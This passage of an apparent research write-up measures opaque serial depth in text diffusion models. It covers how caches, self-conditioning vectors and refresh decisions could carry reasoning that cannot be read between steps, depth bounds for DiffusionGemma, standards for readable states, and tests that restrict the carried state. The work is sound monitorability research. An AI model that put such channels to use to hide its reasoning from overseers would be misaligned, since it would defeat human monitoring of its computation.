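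In the MetaState experiments, both the original and the modified models used caches. If those were ordinary same-layer caches, the original models had some memory of past canvases, but the bound rules out a long hidden chain in them, so any such chain in the modified models came from the memory slots.

### An example with three layers and eight steps

In this example, a network has three layers and its sampler can replace any token on the canvas. As before, step $k$ reads canvas $c_{k-1}$ and produces $c_k$. Position 1 holds the word "seven" until step 5 replaces it with "nine". The sampler recomputes everything at every step except the layer-2 key and value at position 1, which it refreshes only at steps 4 and 8.

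| Step | Canvas it reads | Token at position 1 | Token behind the layer-2 key in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $c_3$ | seven | seven (fresh) |
| 5 | $c_4$ | seven | seven (from step 4) |
| 6 | $c_5$ | nine | seven (from step 4) |
| 7 | $c_6$ | nine | seven (from step 4) |
| 8 | $c_7$ | nine | nine (fresh) |

At step 7, "seven" has been gone from the canvas for two steps, but it can still affect the word the sampler writes at position 2. The path is:

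1. At step 4, layer 1 processes "seven", and the sampler stores the layer-2 key and value computed from the result.
2. At step 7, layer 2 at position 2 attends to the stored key and value.
3. Layer 3 processes the result, and the sampler writes a token on $c_7$.

The path starts at a readable token, crosses three layers and ends at another readable token. Someone who looked only at $c_6$ could not explain the effect, but the word appears on $c_3$. The refresh at step 8 removes the stored copy. After that, "seven" can affect the run only through words the sampler chose while the old key was in use, and those words are visible.

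Making more of the cache stale wouldn't lengthen the longest path. In a three-layer model, layer 1 could use a key from step 2, layer 2 a key from step 4 and layer 3 a key from step 6. The prediction at step 7 would then depend on several old canvases, but no path would cross more than three layers. With self-conditioning, a path from the start of the run could cross 21 layers by the end of step 7 and 24 by the end of step 8.

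The split between layers also affects what a stale entry can contain. A layer-2 key holds the result of one layer of past computation, and two layers remain that can use it. In a 40-layer model, a key at layer 39 could hold the result of 38 layers of computation on an old canvas, but only two layers could use it. Elastic-Cache keeps shallow entries longest, so its oldest information has had little processing and is probably close to a plain record of old tokens.

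### Refresh rules that depend on the network's output

The argument so far takes the refresh times as given. For Fast-dLLM and dKV-Cache, they can be worked out from the canvases, which show when a block is complete, when a position was filled, and how many steps have passed. An adaptive rule instead bases its refresh decisions on hidden vectors, so the decisions themselves can pass information between steps.

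How much this matters depends on where the rule gets its signal. Suppose it compares a layer's new vectors with the ones stored at the same layer and refreshes the positions that differ most. What is in the store depends on the previous refresh, which depended on the one before, so the decisions form a chain across steps. But each link is short. Comparing two vectors of 4,096 numbers takes about 15 levels of computation, while a pass through a large model takes thousands. If $r$ is the depth of one decision, the longest path over $K$ steps is about

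$$N\delta + Kr$$

instead of the $KN\delta$ that self-conditioning allows. Choosing the positions that changed most, as dLLM-Cache does, adds some levels for ranking them.

EntropyCache uses the token distributions, which come from the last layer, to decide when to refresh its cache. That decision determines which keys the first layers use at the next step. Information can therefore pass from the top of the network back to the bottom, so strictly speaking an opaque path can grow by a whole pass at every step. However, the amount of information is extremely small. If the sampler only decides whether to refresh, each step passes on one bit, or 48 bits over 48 steps. A rule that chooses individual positions could pass on more.

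No evidence suggests that any model uses refresh decisions in this way, and a model trained without the cache has had no opportunity to learn to. Reinforcement learning on complete runs with the cache switched on could teach a model to do so. Saving the decisions along with the canvases is an easy precaution, because an auditor who has both can rebuild all the cached entries in parallel, whatever refresh rule was used.

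### Caches that do lengthen the hidden chain

The bound holds only if no layer reads a cached entry that a deeper layer wrote, and the network's input vectors come from tokens alone.

Some models save memory by letting a deep layer reuse the keys of a shallower one, which is harmless because information still moves upward. Letting a shallow layer read from a deeper one creates a loop. Sheffield and colleagues discuss an example from Geiping and colleagues (2025), a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Different loops can share space in its cache, and Sheffield and colleagues conclude that opaque depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

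Suppose a model runs four loops per token but has cache space for two. The third loop overwrites what the first one stored, and the fourth overwrites the second. The next token's first loop then reads entries from the previous token's third loop. Each token therefore adds two loops to the earlier computation before the next token reads the result. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain of computation can reach about 2,000 loops, even though no token gets more than four and the tokens could be meaningless filler.

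People raised this problem in September 2026 about recurrent-depth models that generate text from left to right, not about diffusion models. None of the caching methods described above shares entries between layers in this way, but a diffusion model with looped layers and the same kind of cache would have the same problem across denoising steps.

In code, the thing to compare is the index that the program uses to write to the cache with the one it uses to read from it. In an ordinary cache, both are the layer number. Warning signs include:

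- a loop counter that wraps around, usually through a modulo operation
- a lookup that returns the deepest or most recent entry available
- a stored output from a late layer that the program adds to the input embeddings

Sheffield and colleagues call the last of these an opaque memory when it persists between generations. They count the longest chain of such memories towards a model's depth.

Long answers need several blocks or canvases, and each new one attends to the keys and values of those before it. If the model uses self-conditioning, the keys and values from a block's final denoising pass depend on the self-conditioning input, and through it on every earlier step of that block. Keeping them would carry hidden information into the next block, so with four blocks of 12 steps each, the chain of passes linked this way could be 48 long. Encoding the finished tokens again with the self-conditioning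 input set to zero limits the chain to about 12 passes plus the one that encodes the tokens.

DiffusionGemma's published procedure prevents hidden carryover between canvases, since only the finished tokens of a canvas join the prompt for the next one. According to Engels and colleagues, the model encodes the prompt before starting a canvas and keeps the resulting keys and values fixed throughout the denoising loop.

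Encoding the finished canvas takes an additional pass. Reusing the keys from the last denoising pass would avoid this, saving roughly 8% of the passes at about 12 steps per canvas, but those keys would be slightly out of date. The final tokens are the most probable ones according to the last pass, so the network computes the keys before it selects those tokens.

Fast-dLLM refreshes the keys of finished blocks by running the network on the canvas again. This is safe for LLaDA and Dream, whose only input is tokens. It might not be safe for a model with self-conditioning or a relay vector, because Fast-dLLM's sampler can combine the refresh with an ordinary denoising pass, which would also receive the carried input. Relay's larger test used Fast-dLLM v2, a model that generates text in blocks. That setup could have the same problem if the program does not clear the relay vector before it stores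 a finished block's keys.

A reader can check a particular program by finding the call that fills the cache for a finished block and looking at its inputs. If they are token IDs and positions, with any carried input absent or set to zero, the chain of hidden carryover ends with that block. If the program instead keeps the cache from the last denoising step, the chain may continue.

### The full-refresh check

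To test whether a stale cache affects a model's output, one can refresh everything at every step and compare the results. Some implementations make this easy. dantinox's *Fast-dLLM Block-wise DualCache*, the documentation for a software library, lists settings for the refresh interval and for switching between the two versions of the cache. By default, the library refreshes the cache only at block boundaries.

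Comparing two complete runs is less informative than it seems. Once the runs choose different tokens at one position, their canvases diverge, and later differences could come from the tokens as well as from the cache. It is better to compare predictions on the same canvases:

1. Run the model with its normal cache and save every canvas and every prediction.
2. Give each saved canvas to the network again, with all keys, values and features computed afresh.
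3. Keep any other carryover the same. In a model with self-conditioning, use the saved self-conditioning input from the original run.
4. Measure how far the two predictions differ at each position, and how often the most probable token changes.
5. Repeat step 2 with a different batch size, to see how much of the difference comes from rounding.

If a token-only model's cached and uncached predictions differ by more than rounding error, the cached prediction depended on an earlier canvas. The difference is also an approximation error, because the model as trained predicts from the current canvas alone. The check can't separate dependence on the past from approximation error, since both are the same difference. Neither is evidence of hidden reasoning. With a same-layer cache and a fixed refresh schedule, the old information reached the prediction by a path no deeper than one pass.

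Suppose a fresh pass gives "nine" a probability of 0.8 and the cached pass gives it 0.6, with the rest on "seven". The cache may have kept a useful record of the earlier word, or it may have made the network less accurate. Comparing the accuracy of the two passes over many prompts would show whether the old information helps on average. A benefit would be evidence of useful memory, but not of a longer chain.

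The published accuracy results amount to a rough version of this comparison, since a model without a cache computes everything at every step. Most of the differences are small, but a cache could still change the outputs by fixing some answers and spoiling others. The largest gain is LLaDA's rise from 39.6% to 46.3% on HumanEval with dKV-Cache-Decode. Ma and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may make poor use of their context when they recompute everything. Hidden memory is an unlikely explanation because LLaDA never replaces a visible token, so earlier canvases contain no visible tokens that the current one lacks. The gain is also only 11 problems, and chance could account for part of it.

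If the code breaks either of the two conditions, so that a shallow layer can read what a deeper one wrote or a finished block keeps keys that depend on self-conditioning, a difference could come from a long hidden chain. It therefore makes sense to read the code before running the check. A result of no difference applies only to the cache. Step 3 deliberately leaves self-conditioning in place, so a model that uses it could still depend on it heavily.

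## Calculating how much hidden serial computation a model can do

The kind of carryover determines whether a hidden chain of computation can run across denoising steps. The chain's length also depends on the size of the network and the number of steps. Opaque serial depth combines these factors into a single number, the length of the longest stretch of computation between one readable point and the next. It is an upper limit on what the design allows, and a model may use far less.

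### The depth of one pass

Nearly all the depth of a Transformer comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Each gate in the circuit takes at most two inputs, so a sum of $n$ terms takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the count on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- A neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes 2 levels.
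- A neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four inputs by weights in parallel (1 level), adds the results (2 levels) and applies the activation function (1 level), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, which takes 3 levels.

The total is 9. With eight neurons in each hidden layer, both sums would need one more level, raising the total to 11. Extra width adds little depth because the extra work happens in parallel.

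A Transformer layer has six long sums, one after another:

1. Computing queries, keys and values, with sums over the width $d$.
2. Comparing a query with a key, with a sum over the size $h$ of one attention head.
3. Averaging the values, with a sum over the $S$ positions in the sequence.
4. Combining the heads, with a sum over $d$.
5. Expanding the result in the layer's feed-forward network, with sums over $d$.
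6. Shrinking it again, with sums over the larger width $m$ of that network.

Sheffield and colleagues add these up and allow 8 levels per layer for everything else. For a network of $L$ layers,

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(3\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 h\rceil + \lceil\log_2 m\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 8\big)$$

Heads usually have about 128 dimensions, which gives 7 levels, and the feed-forward network is usually four times as wide as the rest, which gives $\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + 2$. Substituting both gives the simpler form

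$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

Take a hypothetical model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Both logarithms are 12, so one pass has a depth of

$$32 \times (48 + 12 + 17) = 32 \times 77 = 2{,}464$$

Doubling the sequence length adds 32 levels and doubling the width adds 128, but doubling the number of layers adds 2,464. The formula leaves out the output layer and the choice of a token, which together add 32 levels per pass in Sheffield and colleagues' detailed count for Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model.

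### Adding the denoising steps

Suppose the hypothetical model runs for 64 denoising steps, and we can read its tokens but not any vectors it carries between steps. The arguments about each kind of carryover then give the following depths.

| What the sampler does | Calculation | Longest opaque path |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on tokens only | 2,464 | 2,464 |
| Also reuses a same-layer cache, refreshed on a fixed schedule | 2,464 | 2,464 |
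| Also reuses a same-layer cache, refreshed when stored vectors have drifted | 2,464 + 64 × 15 | about 3,400 |
| Recomputes the self-conditioning input from zeros at every step | 2 × 2,464 | 4,928 |
| Feeds vectors back, but clears them every 16 steps | 16 × 2,464 | 39,424 |
| Feeds vectors back throughout the run | 64 × 2,464 | about 157,700 |

A same-layer cache adds almost no serial computation because every path through it still goes up through the layers only once. The 15 levels per step in the third row come from comparing two vectors of 4,096 numbers.

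The last figure applies to designs such as Loopholing, which feeds the last layer's output directly into the next denoising step. A soft embedding takes slightly longer to compute, because the output layer adds about 12 levels and the weighted average over a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens adds 18. Over 64 denoising steps, this comes to about 1,900 extra levels, or 1%.

An autoregressive model would need 2,048 layers to have a depth of 157,700 in a single pass. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that has a readable chain of thought and a depth above 17,000. Across open models, depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. They estimate that if developers kept scaling ordinary Transformers and training compute kept growing fivefold every year, depth would grow by about 22% per year. At that rate, depth would take about two decades to increase 64-fold,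 whereas feeding vectors back for 64 steps gives the same increase immediately.

### The published bounds for DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the hidden serial computation that DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model it is based on, can do. They used the open-source calculator from Brown-Cohen's team, which analyzes a model's code and adds up the depth of its operations. They set the sequence length to 256,000 tokens for every model.

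| Model | State between denoising steps | Upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | none | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | opaque | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The lower figure applies only if both the canvases and the self-conditioning vectors count as readable. If only the canvases do, the longest path can still run through the vectors for the whole run.

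The higher figure assumes 48 steps, the most that a canvas can take. With early stopping, DiffusionGemma normally uses 12 to 16, and Engels and colleagues estimate that its usual depth is about a third of the maximum. The two bounds allow a slightly more exact estimate. The lower one covers a single step, so if depth grows linearly with the number of steps, simple arithmetic gives

$$\frac{608{,}016 - 23{,}571}{47} = 12{,}435 \text{ per step}, \qquad 23{,}571 - 12{,}435 = 11{,}136 \text{ once}$$

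The division leaves no remainder, which is consistent with the assumption. Under that assumption, a run of 12 steps would have a depth of 160,356 and a run of 16 steps would have a depth of 210,096, about 7.6 and 9.9 times the figure for Gemma.

These ratios are less reliable than they look. A denoising step runs the same transformer as Gemma, plus a small network for the self-conditioning input, so it can't be shallower than a pass through Gemma. Yet this arithmetic makes it about 40% shallower.

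The cause is probably the way both models handle their experts. They are mixture-of-experts models, in which every layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Google's model card, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, lists 128 experts, of which 8 are active for any token, plus one that all tokens share. The code sorts the tokens by expert, runs each expert on its batch, and then restores the original order. Sorting a long list takes many levels, and the calculator counts them. Engels and colleagues point out that the sort adds no real depth, because the code does it only for speed and then undoes it.

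The number of levels grows with the number of tokens to sort. Gemma's bound presumably includes sorting 256,000 tokens in every layer, whereas a denoising pass sorts only the 256 tokens of the canvas. If the sort were left out, Gemma's bound would probably fall by more than DiffusionGemma's, and the ratio would rise. The asymptotic formulas that Engels and colleagues derive by hand leave the sort out, and they give a ratio roughly equal to the number of steps. So if the carried state is opaque, the ratio for normal use may be closer to 12–16 than to 7.6–9.9, and the maximum may be closer to 48 than to 28.6.

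The calculator's other results also suggest that the code for the experts makes a large difference. Gemma 4 31B has more parameters than the 26B model but a bound of only 13,750. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had earlier concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, because their example had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But their example had 28 layers, 20 fewer than Gemma 3 12B, and a sequence of only 512 tokens.

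### Two ways of counting gates

The figures of 157,700 for the hypothetical model and 608,016 for DiffusionGemma are not comparable because the two research groups count gates differently. Both groups also did the calculation for Gemma 3 1B, so the difference is easy to measure.

| Count for Gemma 3 1B | Depth |
|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, automatic calculator | 5,728 |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by hand | 4,490 |
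| Sheffield and colleagues, by hand | 1,954 |
| The short formula, with 26 layers, width 1,152 and 32,768 tokens | 1,976 |

The calculator's results are about 28% higher than the hand counts because it follows the code literally. For example, it may count adding a constant as a separate level, even when the constant could be part of an existing sum.

The remaining difference comes from how the papers define a gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow a gate to combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, or to apply a function to one number. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add them and apply the activation function. This takes three levels under the first definition. Sheffield and colleagues also pack two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit value, which saves a level in many sums, and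 compute normalization factors alongside other operations.

Normalization makes the biggest difference. For a layer with a 512-token attention window, the hand counts are 169 and 73 levels. The four normalization steps around the attention and feed-forward parts account for 68 of the 169.

Applying the short formula to DiffusionGemma shows how much the method matters. The model card lists 30 layers, and Hugging Face's *DiffusionGemma*, the documentation for the software that runs the model, gives a default width of 2,304. The released model could have a different width, but any value from 2,049 to 4,096 leads to the same result:

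$$30 \times (48 + 18 + 17) = 2{,}490 \text{ per pass}$$

Forty-eight steps would then have a depth of about 119,500. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes ordinary feed-forward networks and attention over the whole sequence in every layer. But DeepMind's bound for one pass of Gemma 4 26B A4B is 8.5 times as high, much more than the threefold difference for Gemma 3 1B. The sort could account for much of the remaining difference.

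The count by Sheffield and colleagues has its own artefact. Each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers runs two repeated normalization procedures of 100 levels each, which adds 12,200 levels in total. These procedures can't contribute to reasoning, because each handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their definition and suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

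### How many bits fit through

Depth is the length of the chain. Channel capacity is a separate quantity that measures, in bits, how much information each step can pass on.

A token chosen from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens holds at most $\log_2 V$ bits. NVIDIA (2026) gives DiffusionGemma's vocabulary size as 262,144, which is $2^{18}$, so a token holds at most 18 bits and a canvas of 256 tokens holds at most 4,608. A vector of $d$ numbers, stored with $b$ bits each, holds at most $db$ bits. A self-conditioning vector of 2,304 numbers with 16 bits each therefore holds at most 36,864 bits, 2,048 times the maximum for a token.

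| Passed from one step to the next | Capacity |
|---|---|
| A decision to refresh a cache or not | 1 bit |
| One DiffusionGemma token | 18 bits |
| DiffusionGemma's whole canvas | 4,608 bits |
| One self-conditioning vector | 36,864 bits |
| MetaState's memory of 64 slots | about 1 million bits |
| DiffusionGemma's whole self-conditioning matrix | about 9.4 million bits |

The vector and matrix figures assume that the released model's width is 2,304, and they change in proportion to that width. The MetaState figure also assumes 16 bits per number.

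The number of bits a channel carries between steps does not determine how much serial depth it adds. In the hypothetical model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a hidden vector holds 65,536 bits per position. A cache holds a key and a value for every layer. If each is as wide as the model, the cache holds 64 times as many bits, about 4.2 million per position. Yet the same-layer cache adds almost no depth, while the hidden vector multiplies the depth by 64. The hidden digit in the toy sampler takes up only $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, but it can extend the chain through every step, so even a narrow channel can allow long hidden reasoning.

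### Why capacity is not information used

Let $h_k$ be everything a step carries besides the canvas $c_k$, let $F$ be everything the model does afterwards, and let $n$ be the number of positions. Then

$$I(h_k; F \mid c_k) \;\le\; H(h_k \mid c_k) \;\le\; n\,d\,b$$

The right-hand side is the capacity. $H(h_k \mid c_k)$ is the uncertainty about the carried vectors that remains once the canvas is known. $I(h_k; F \mid c_k)$ is how much information the vectors provide about the rest of the run beyond what the canvas provides. The two sides of each inequality can differ enormously.

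Uncertainty is lower than capacity because the network produces only a tiny share of the possible vectors. When DiffusionGemma is nearly certain of a token, the soft embedding is close to that token's embedding, so it carries little more information than the token's 18 bits. For a fixed prompt, the canvases so far determine the whole matrix, apart from rounding. After 12 steps, the matrix therefore holds at most 12 canvases of 4,608 bits each, or 55,296 bits, which is 0.6% of its capacity. An auditor who has the canvases already has all of this information but lacks a way to extract it without replaying the run, which is the problem that depth measures.

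The other gap exists because the next step may not use everything it receives. A vector might record that the second choice had a probability of 0.41 rather than 0.40, but if the model writes the same text either way, that detail had no effect. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma performs as well when each position feeds back only its eight most probable tokens. Eight token identities with 16-bit probabilities take 272 bits, less than 1% of the vector's capacity. The rest of the vector's information may still influence the model in ways that benchmark scores don't reflect.

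Tokens also carry less information than their capacity. If the network gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the choice between them carries at most 0.97 bits.

### Which states count as readable

The difference between 1.1 and 28.6 depends entirely on whether the self-conditioning vectors are readable. DeepMind's researchers determine this by experimenting on the trained model, while Redwood Research determines it before training, from the model's design and training plan.

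Engels and colleagues found that a few tokens per position are enough, and they also checked whether those tokens make sense to a person. Most were guesses at the text around that position. They therefore consider the state between steps largely interpretable, which reduces the hidden serial depth by a factor of 26. They also have reason to expect this result, because multiplying by the embedding matrix pushes the vectors towards the embeddings of real tokens.

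Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach a similar view from how such models train. They rank six kinds of intermediate state from most to least interpretable:

1. the chain of thought of a model that has had only ordinary instruction tuning
2. the intermediate steps of a text diffusion model
3. the chain of thought of a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems
4. mixtures of tokens, in which a model receives its whole predicted distribution instead of one token
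5. continuous thoughts, in which a model receives its own last hidden vector
6. the ordinary activations inside a Transformer

Diffusion steps rank above the reasoning text of current autoregressive models because training usually applies one denoising step and compares its output directly with human text, so nothing rewards that output for helping a later step. They add that this would no longer hold if training ran several steps before computing the loss, as Relay and MetaState do. DiffusionGemma's reinforcement learning on complete runs also weakens the argument. They reason that states that mix tokens are still made of tokens and that the model's training hasn't changed. This only partly fits DiffusionGemma, because its training included soft embeddings as inputs.

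Sheffield and colleagues call a state natural-language-rooted, and therefore readable, if it meets these conditions:

- Training first taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few with an obvious function, such as a marker for the end of a text.
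- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data.
- No gradient passes back through the state during training. Sheffield and colleagues think this already follows from the other conditions, but they state it separately because it is such a likely way for a state to become unreadable.

LLaDA and Dream meet these conditions, so token-only diffusion is shallow by this standard. Soft embeddings violate the conditions because they expand the output space from a list of tokens to all mixtures of those tokens. According to Sheffield and colleagues, a sum of several embeddings has no clear counterpart in natural language. Even sampling a few real tokens and averaging their embeddings would violate the conditions. Sheffield and colleagues classify Plaid, CADD and DiffusionGemma as deep.

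CADD is difficult to classify by this standard. With the hard option, every guess is a real token, and a log of the guessed tokens and the noise is enough to rebuild the carried vector. CADD still counts as deep because the network receives a continuous vector that was never text.

The main advantage of Redwood's standard is that a developer can apply it before spending money on training. The developer also doesn't have to choose test tasks or decide how hard to push a model to hide its reasoning. The drawback is that the result doesn't depend on what the model learns. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Similarly, DiffusionGemma's vectors count as opaque even if they contain only guesses at the next draft.

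Sheffield and colleagues consider DeepMind's work on reading these vectors worthwhile, but they doubt that such white-box methods, which examine a model's internal states, can fully replace a readable chain of thought. They predict that the methods will become less effective as models grow, though no experiment on a larger diffusion model has tested this. They also expect models with a lot of room for hidden reasoning to be harder to interpret, because these models will probably learn less human ways of reasoning, such as following several lines of thought at once or using concepts that people don't have. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design or much more reinforcement learning could make the carried state far more opaque, and they say their case for treating it as readable is "not airtight".

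Another problem with the figure of 1.1 is that depth is the length of the longest opaque path, so showing that most of the carried information is readable doesn't shorten it. A few unreadable bits per step would be enough to keep the path going, as the hidden digit shows. The experiments make it unlikely that DiffusionGemma does much of its benchmark work this way, and they are better evidence about that model than a general rule about designs. But they only establish what the model usually does, and 28.6 is still the figure for anyone who needs a limit on what it could do (subject to the sorting artefact).

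### Rules based on bits or gradients

Redwood's standard requires judgment about the training process, particularly about what counts as treating tokens as different data. Sheffield and colleagues therefore consider a rule that needs almost no judgment, under which a state counts as a readable bottleneck wherever the model outputs only a small number of bits at a time. An autoregressive model that outputs one token per pass would still count as shallow, but every diffusion model, including LLaDA, would count as deep because each step outputs a whole canvas. With DiffusionGemma's vocabulary and canvas size, a canvas is 4,608 bits, compared with 18 for a single token.

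The rule would also allow models that reason in newly invented tokens unrelated to any human language, since a new token holds no more bits than an old one. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a drawback, but not necessarily a decisive one, because designs with a wide continuous channel may become useful sooner. They also mention an argument that a tight limit could backfire by encouraging the model to pack hidden meaning into its few tokens.

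Caches make the rule hard to write down. One pass could store thousands of tokens' worth of results, and later passes could output them one at a time, with every pass staying within the limit. Forbidding caches would rule out nearly every language model.

Sheffield and colleagues suggest two fixes. One caps the total number of bits passing through the bottlenecks at a fixed fraction of the total computation. The other caps the computation for any one token at a fixed multiple of the average, excluding the initial processing of the prompt. Both limits would need to be chosen carefully. A fraction that is too strict would rule out small models, and some uses, such as controlling a robot in real time, may need passes of very different lengths.

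Another alternative keeps only the condition about gradients, so any output would count as readable, however many bits it held, as long as training never passed gradients back through it. Ordinary self-conditioning would then be shallow because of its stop-gradient, and so would Loopholing. Sheffield and colleagues consider this condition useful as part of a definition but too weak alone, partly because a future training method might have the same effect without backpropagation.

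The table applies all four standards to designs from earlier sections. The verdicts on LLaDA and DiffusionGemma in the first two columns come from the researchers, and the other entries follow from the wording of each standard.

| Carried state | DeepMind's approach | Natural-language-rooted | Few bits per step | No gradients through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA's canvas | readable | readable | opaque | readable |
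| DiffusionGemma's soft embeddings | largely readable, by experiment | opaque | opaque | readable if training used a stop-gradient |
| Loopholing's hidden vectors | undecided without experiments | opaque | opaque | readable |
| Relay's hidden vectors | probably opaque | opaque | opaque | opaque |
| MetaState's memory | probably opaque | opaque | opaque | opaque |

### Asking developers to disclose depth

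Outsiders can calculate these figures only for open models. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to report them for closed models too. The reports would give the rough distribution of opaque serial depth over all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Without reports on these prototypes, research on new designs could move faster than public understanding of them.

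Third parties would verify the reports. Redwood Research suggests that they wouldn't need to see the designs, because employee interviews and a whistleblower channel could be enough. Companies would also share evidence roughly every six months about how readable their models' reasoning is, and publish a policy on how they trade readability against performance.

To keep a design secret, a company could report depth as a multiple of the depth of some open model. It would have to use the same method for both, including any tricks that shorten the circuit. Reporting a multiple removes most of the disagreement about gates. In the counts by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B is 2.60 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B by hand and 2.59 times as deep by calculator, although the calculator's absolute figures are 28% higher. But a multiple is unreliable if an artefact affects one model more than the other,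 as the sort probably does for Gemma and DiffusionGemma.

OpenAI made one such statement after people raised concerns about the design of GPT-6 Astra. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said its frontier models were within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. Outsiders also don't know GPT-4's depth, so they can't convert the statement into a number of levels.

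Measuring depth would also miss some hidden communication. Redwood Research notes that agents could share parts of their caches, which might pass on a lot of unreadable information while adding little depth. It asks companies to report separately whether their agents communicate or store memories in a form that people can't read.

A useful report on a diffusion model would have to state the number of steps and which states count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth in actual use the most important figure and the usual range additional information. For DiffusionGemma, a report based on DeepMind's published bounds would give a depth of up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B at 48 steps, about 7.6 to 9.9 times at the usual 12 to 16, and 1.1 times if the self-conditioning vectors count as readable.

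## Testing whether the model needs what is carried

A model may do much less hidden computation than its opaque serial depth allows. To find out whether a particular model relies on its carryover, researchers restrict what passes between steps and check whether the model gets worse. For a model with self-conditioning, the procedure is:

1. Choose the tasks, and fix the prompts, the random seeds and the sampler settings.
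2. Run the model normally, and record its accuracy, the number of passes and the length of its answers.
3. Run it on the same tasks again, replacing the carried vectors at every step with a restricted version. The sampler still draws tokens from the full prediction, so that only the carryover changes.
4. Compare the two sets of results.

If accuracy holds up, the model can do those tasks without the missing information. If accuracy falls, the model may have needed that information, or the replacement may have caused errors because it was unlike any input the model was trained on.

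### What each restriction leaves in the channel

Zeroing the vectors removes all the information they carry and leaves a token-only bottleneck between denoising steps. This is the most severe restriction, but the network has already been trained with zeros as input. Yao and colleagues trained PreDiff-LM without self-conditioning, which is a different test from zeroing the vectors in a trained model.

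Milder restrictions change the predicted probabilities before the sampler averages the token embeddings. One can keep only the most probable token at each position, the $k$ most probable, or every token whose probability reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.03 leaves at most 33 tokens, because 34 of them would have a total probability above 1. The number kept also depends on how certain the network is:

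| Prediction at one position | Top token | Top 8 | Threshold of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.04, 0.02 and a long tail | 1 token | 8 tokens | 4 tokens |
| 0.99 and a long tail | 1 token | 8 tokens, 7 of them negligible | 1 token |
| Nothing above 0.02 | 1 weak token | 8 weak tokens | none |

Even the top token can give the next step a lot of information, because the canvas contains only random tokens at the positions where DiffusionGemma's sampler has rejected the candidate.

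Keeping a few tokens doesn't break a chain of hidden steps. In the toy sampler, the hidden 4 and 8 could each be carried to the next step as the top token at a position where the canvas has something else. The model would still get the right answer through a chain of three passes, but the 4 and the 8 would appear in a log of the retained tokens.

Truncation tests whether the information the model needs fits into a few tokens per position. If an operator leaves the restriction on permanently, only those tokens and their probabilities can pass through the channel, and the operator can log them all. A successful test on some benchmarks does not guarantee that the unrestricted model passes nothing else through the channel.

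One can break the chain without zeroing the vectors by recomputing them at every step from the current canvas alone, as training does. If the model does equally well this way, it doesn't need hidden chains longer than two passes for the tasks tested.

### DeepMind's test on DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues tried both top-$k$ and threshold restrictions on DiffusionGemma, applying them at every position and step. They kept the exact probabilities of the retained tokens and spread the rest evenly over all the others. For example, if four retained tokens have a total probability of 0.94, the remaining 0.06 is split among about 262,000 other tokens, at roughly 0.0000002 each. This adds nearly the same background vector to the soft embedding at every position, scaled by the leftover probability. The background adds almost no information, because the leftover probability can be calculated from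 the retained ones.

The restriction comes after the temperature has sharpened the prediction, so a fixed threshold lets less through as the temperature falls during the run. Suppose the network gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. At the starting temperature of 0.8, the second token's probability becomes 0.06, which passes a threshold of 0.03. At the final temperature of 0.4, it becomes 0.004, which is below the threshold.

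The tests covered programming (Natural2Code and LiveCodeBench), GPQA science questions, and variants of AMC, AIME and IMO competition math problems. Keeping more tokens generally raised the scores. Keeping eight tokens per position, or using a threshold of 0.03, was enough to match the unrestricted model.

Engels and colleagues warn that spreading probability evenly over unlikely tokens produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on, so their method may overstate the damage. This could account for some of the loss they saw when they kept fewer than eight tokens, but it doesn't undermine the result at eight, where they saw no loss. They also suggest other ways to handle the discarded probability, such as removing the unlikely tokens or weighting them by how common they are in ordinary text.

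A bigger limitation is that the model could write out its reasoning before answering. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model writes about 5,600 tokens per GPQA question in this mode, which fills 22 canvases. The carried vectors reset to zero at the start of each canvas, and the model can write down any intermediate result it needs later. These benchmarks therefore never require it to keep a result in the vectors.

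A harder test would use questions with answers that fit on one canvas, with thinking switched off. GPQA isn't ideal, since its answers average 726 tokens, or about three canvases, even without thinking. Engels and colleagues list finding specific problems on which the restriction fails as an open problem.

### Keeping only the top token

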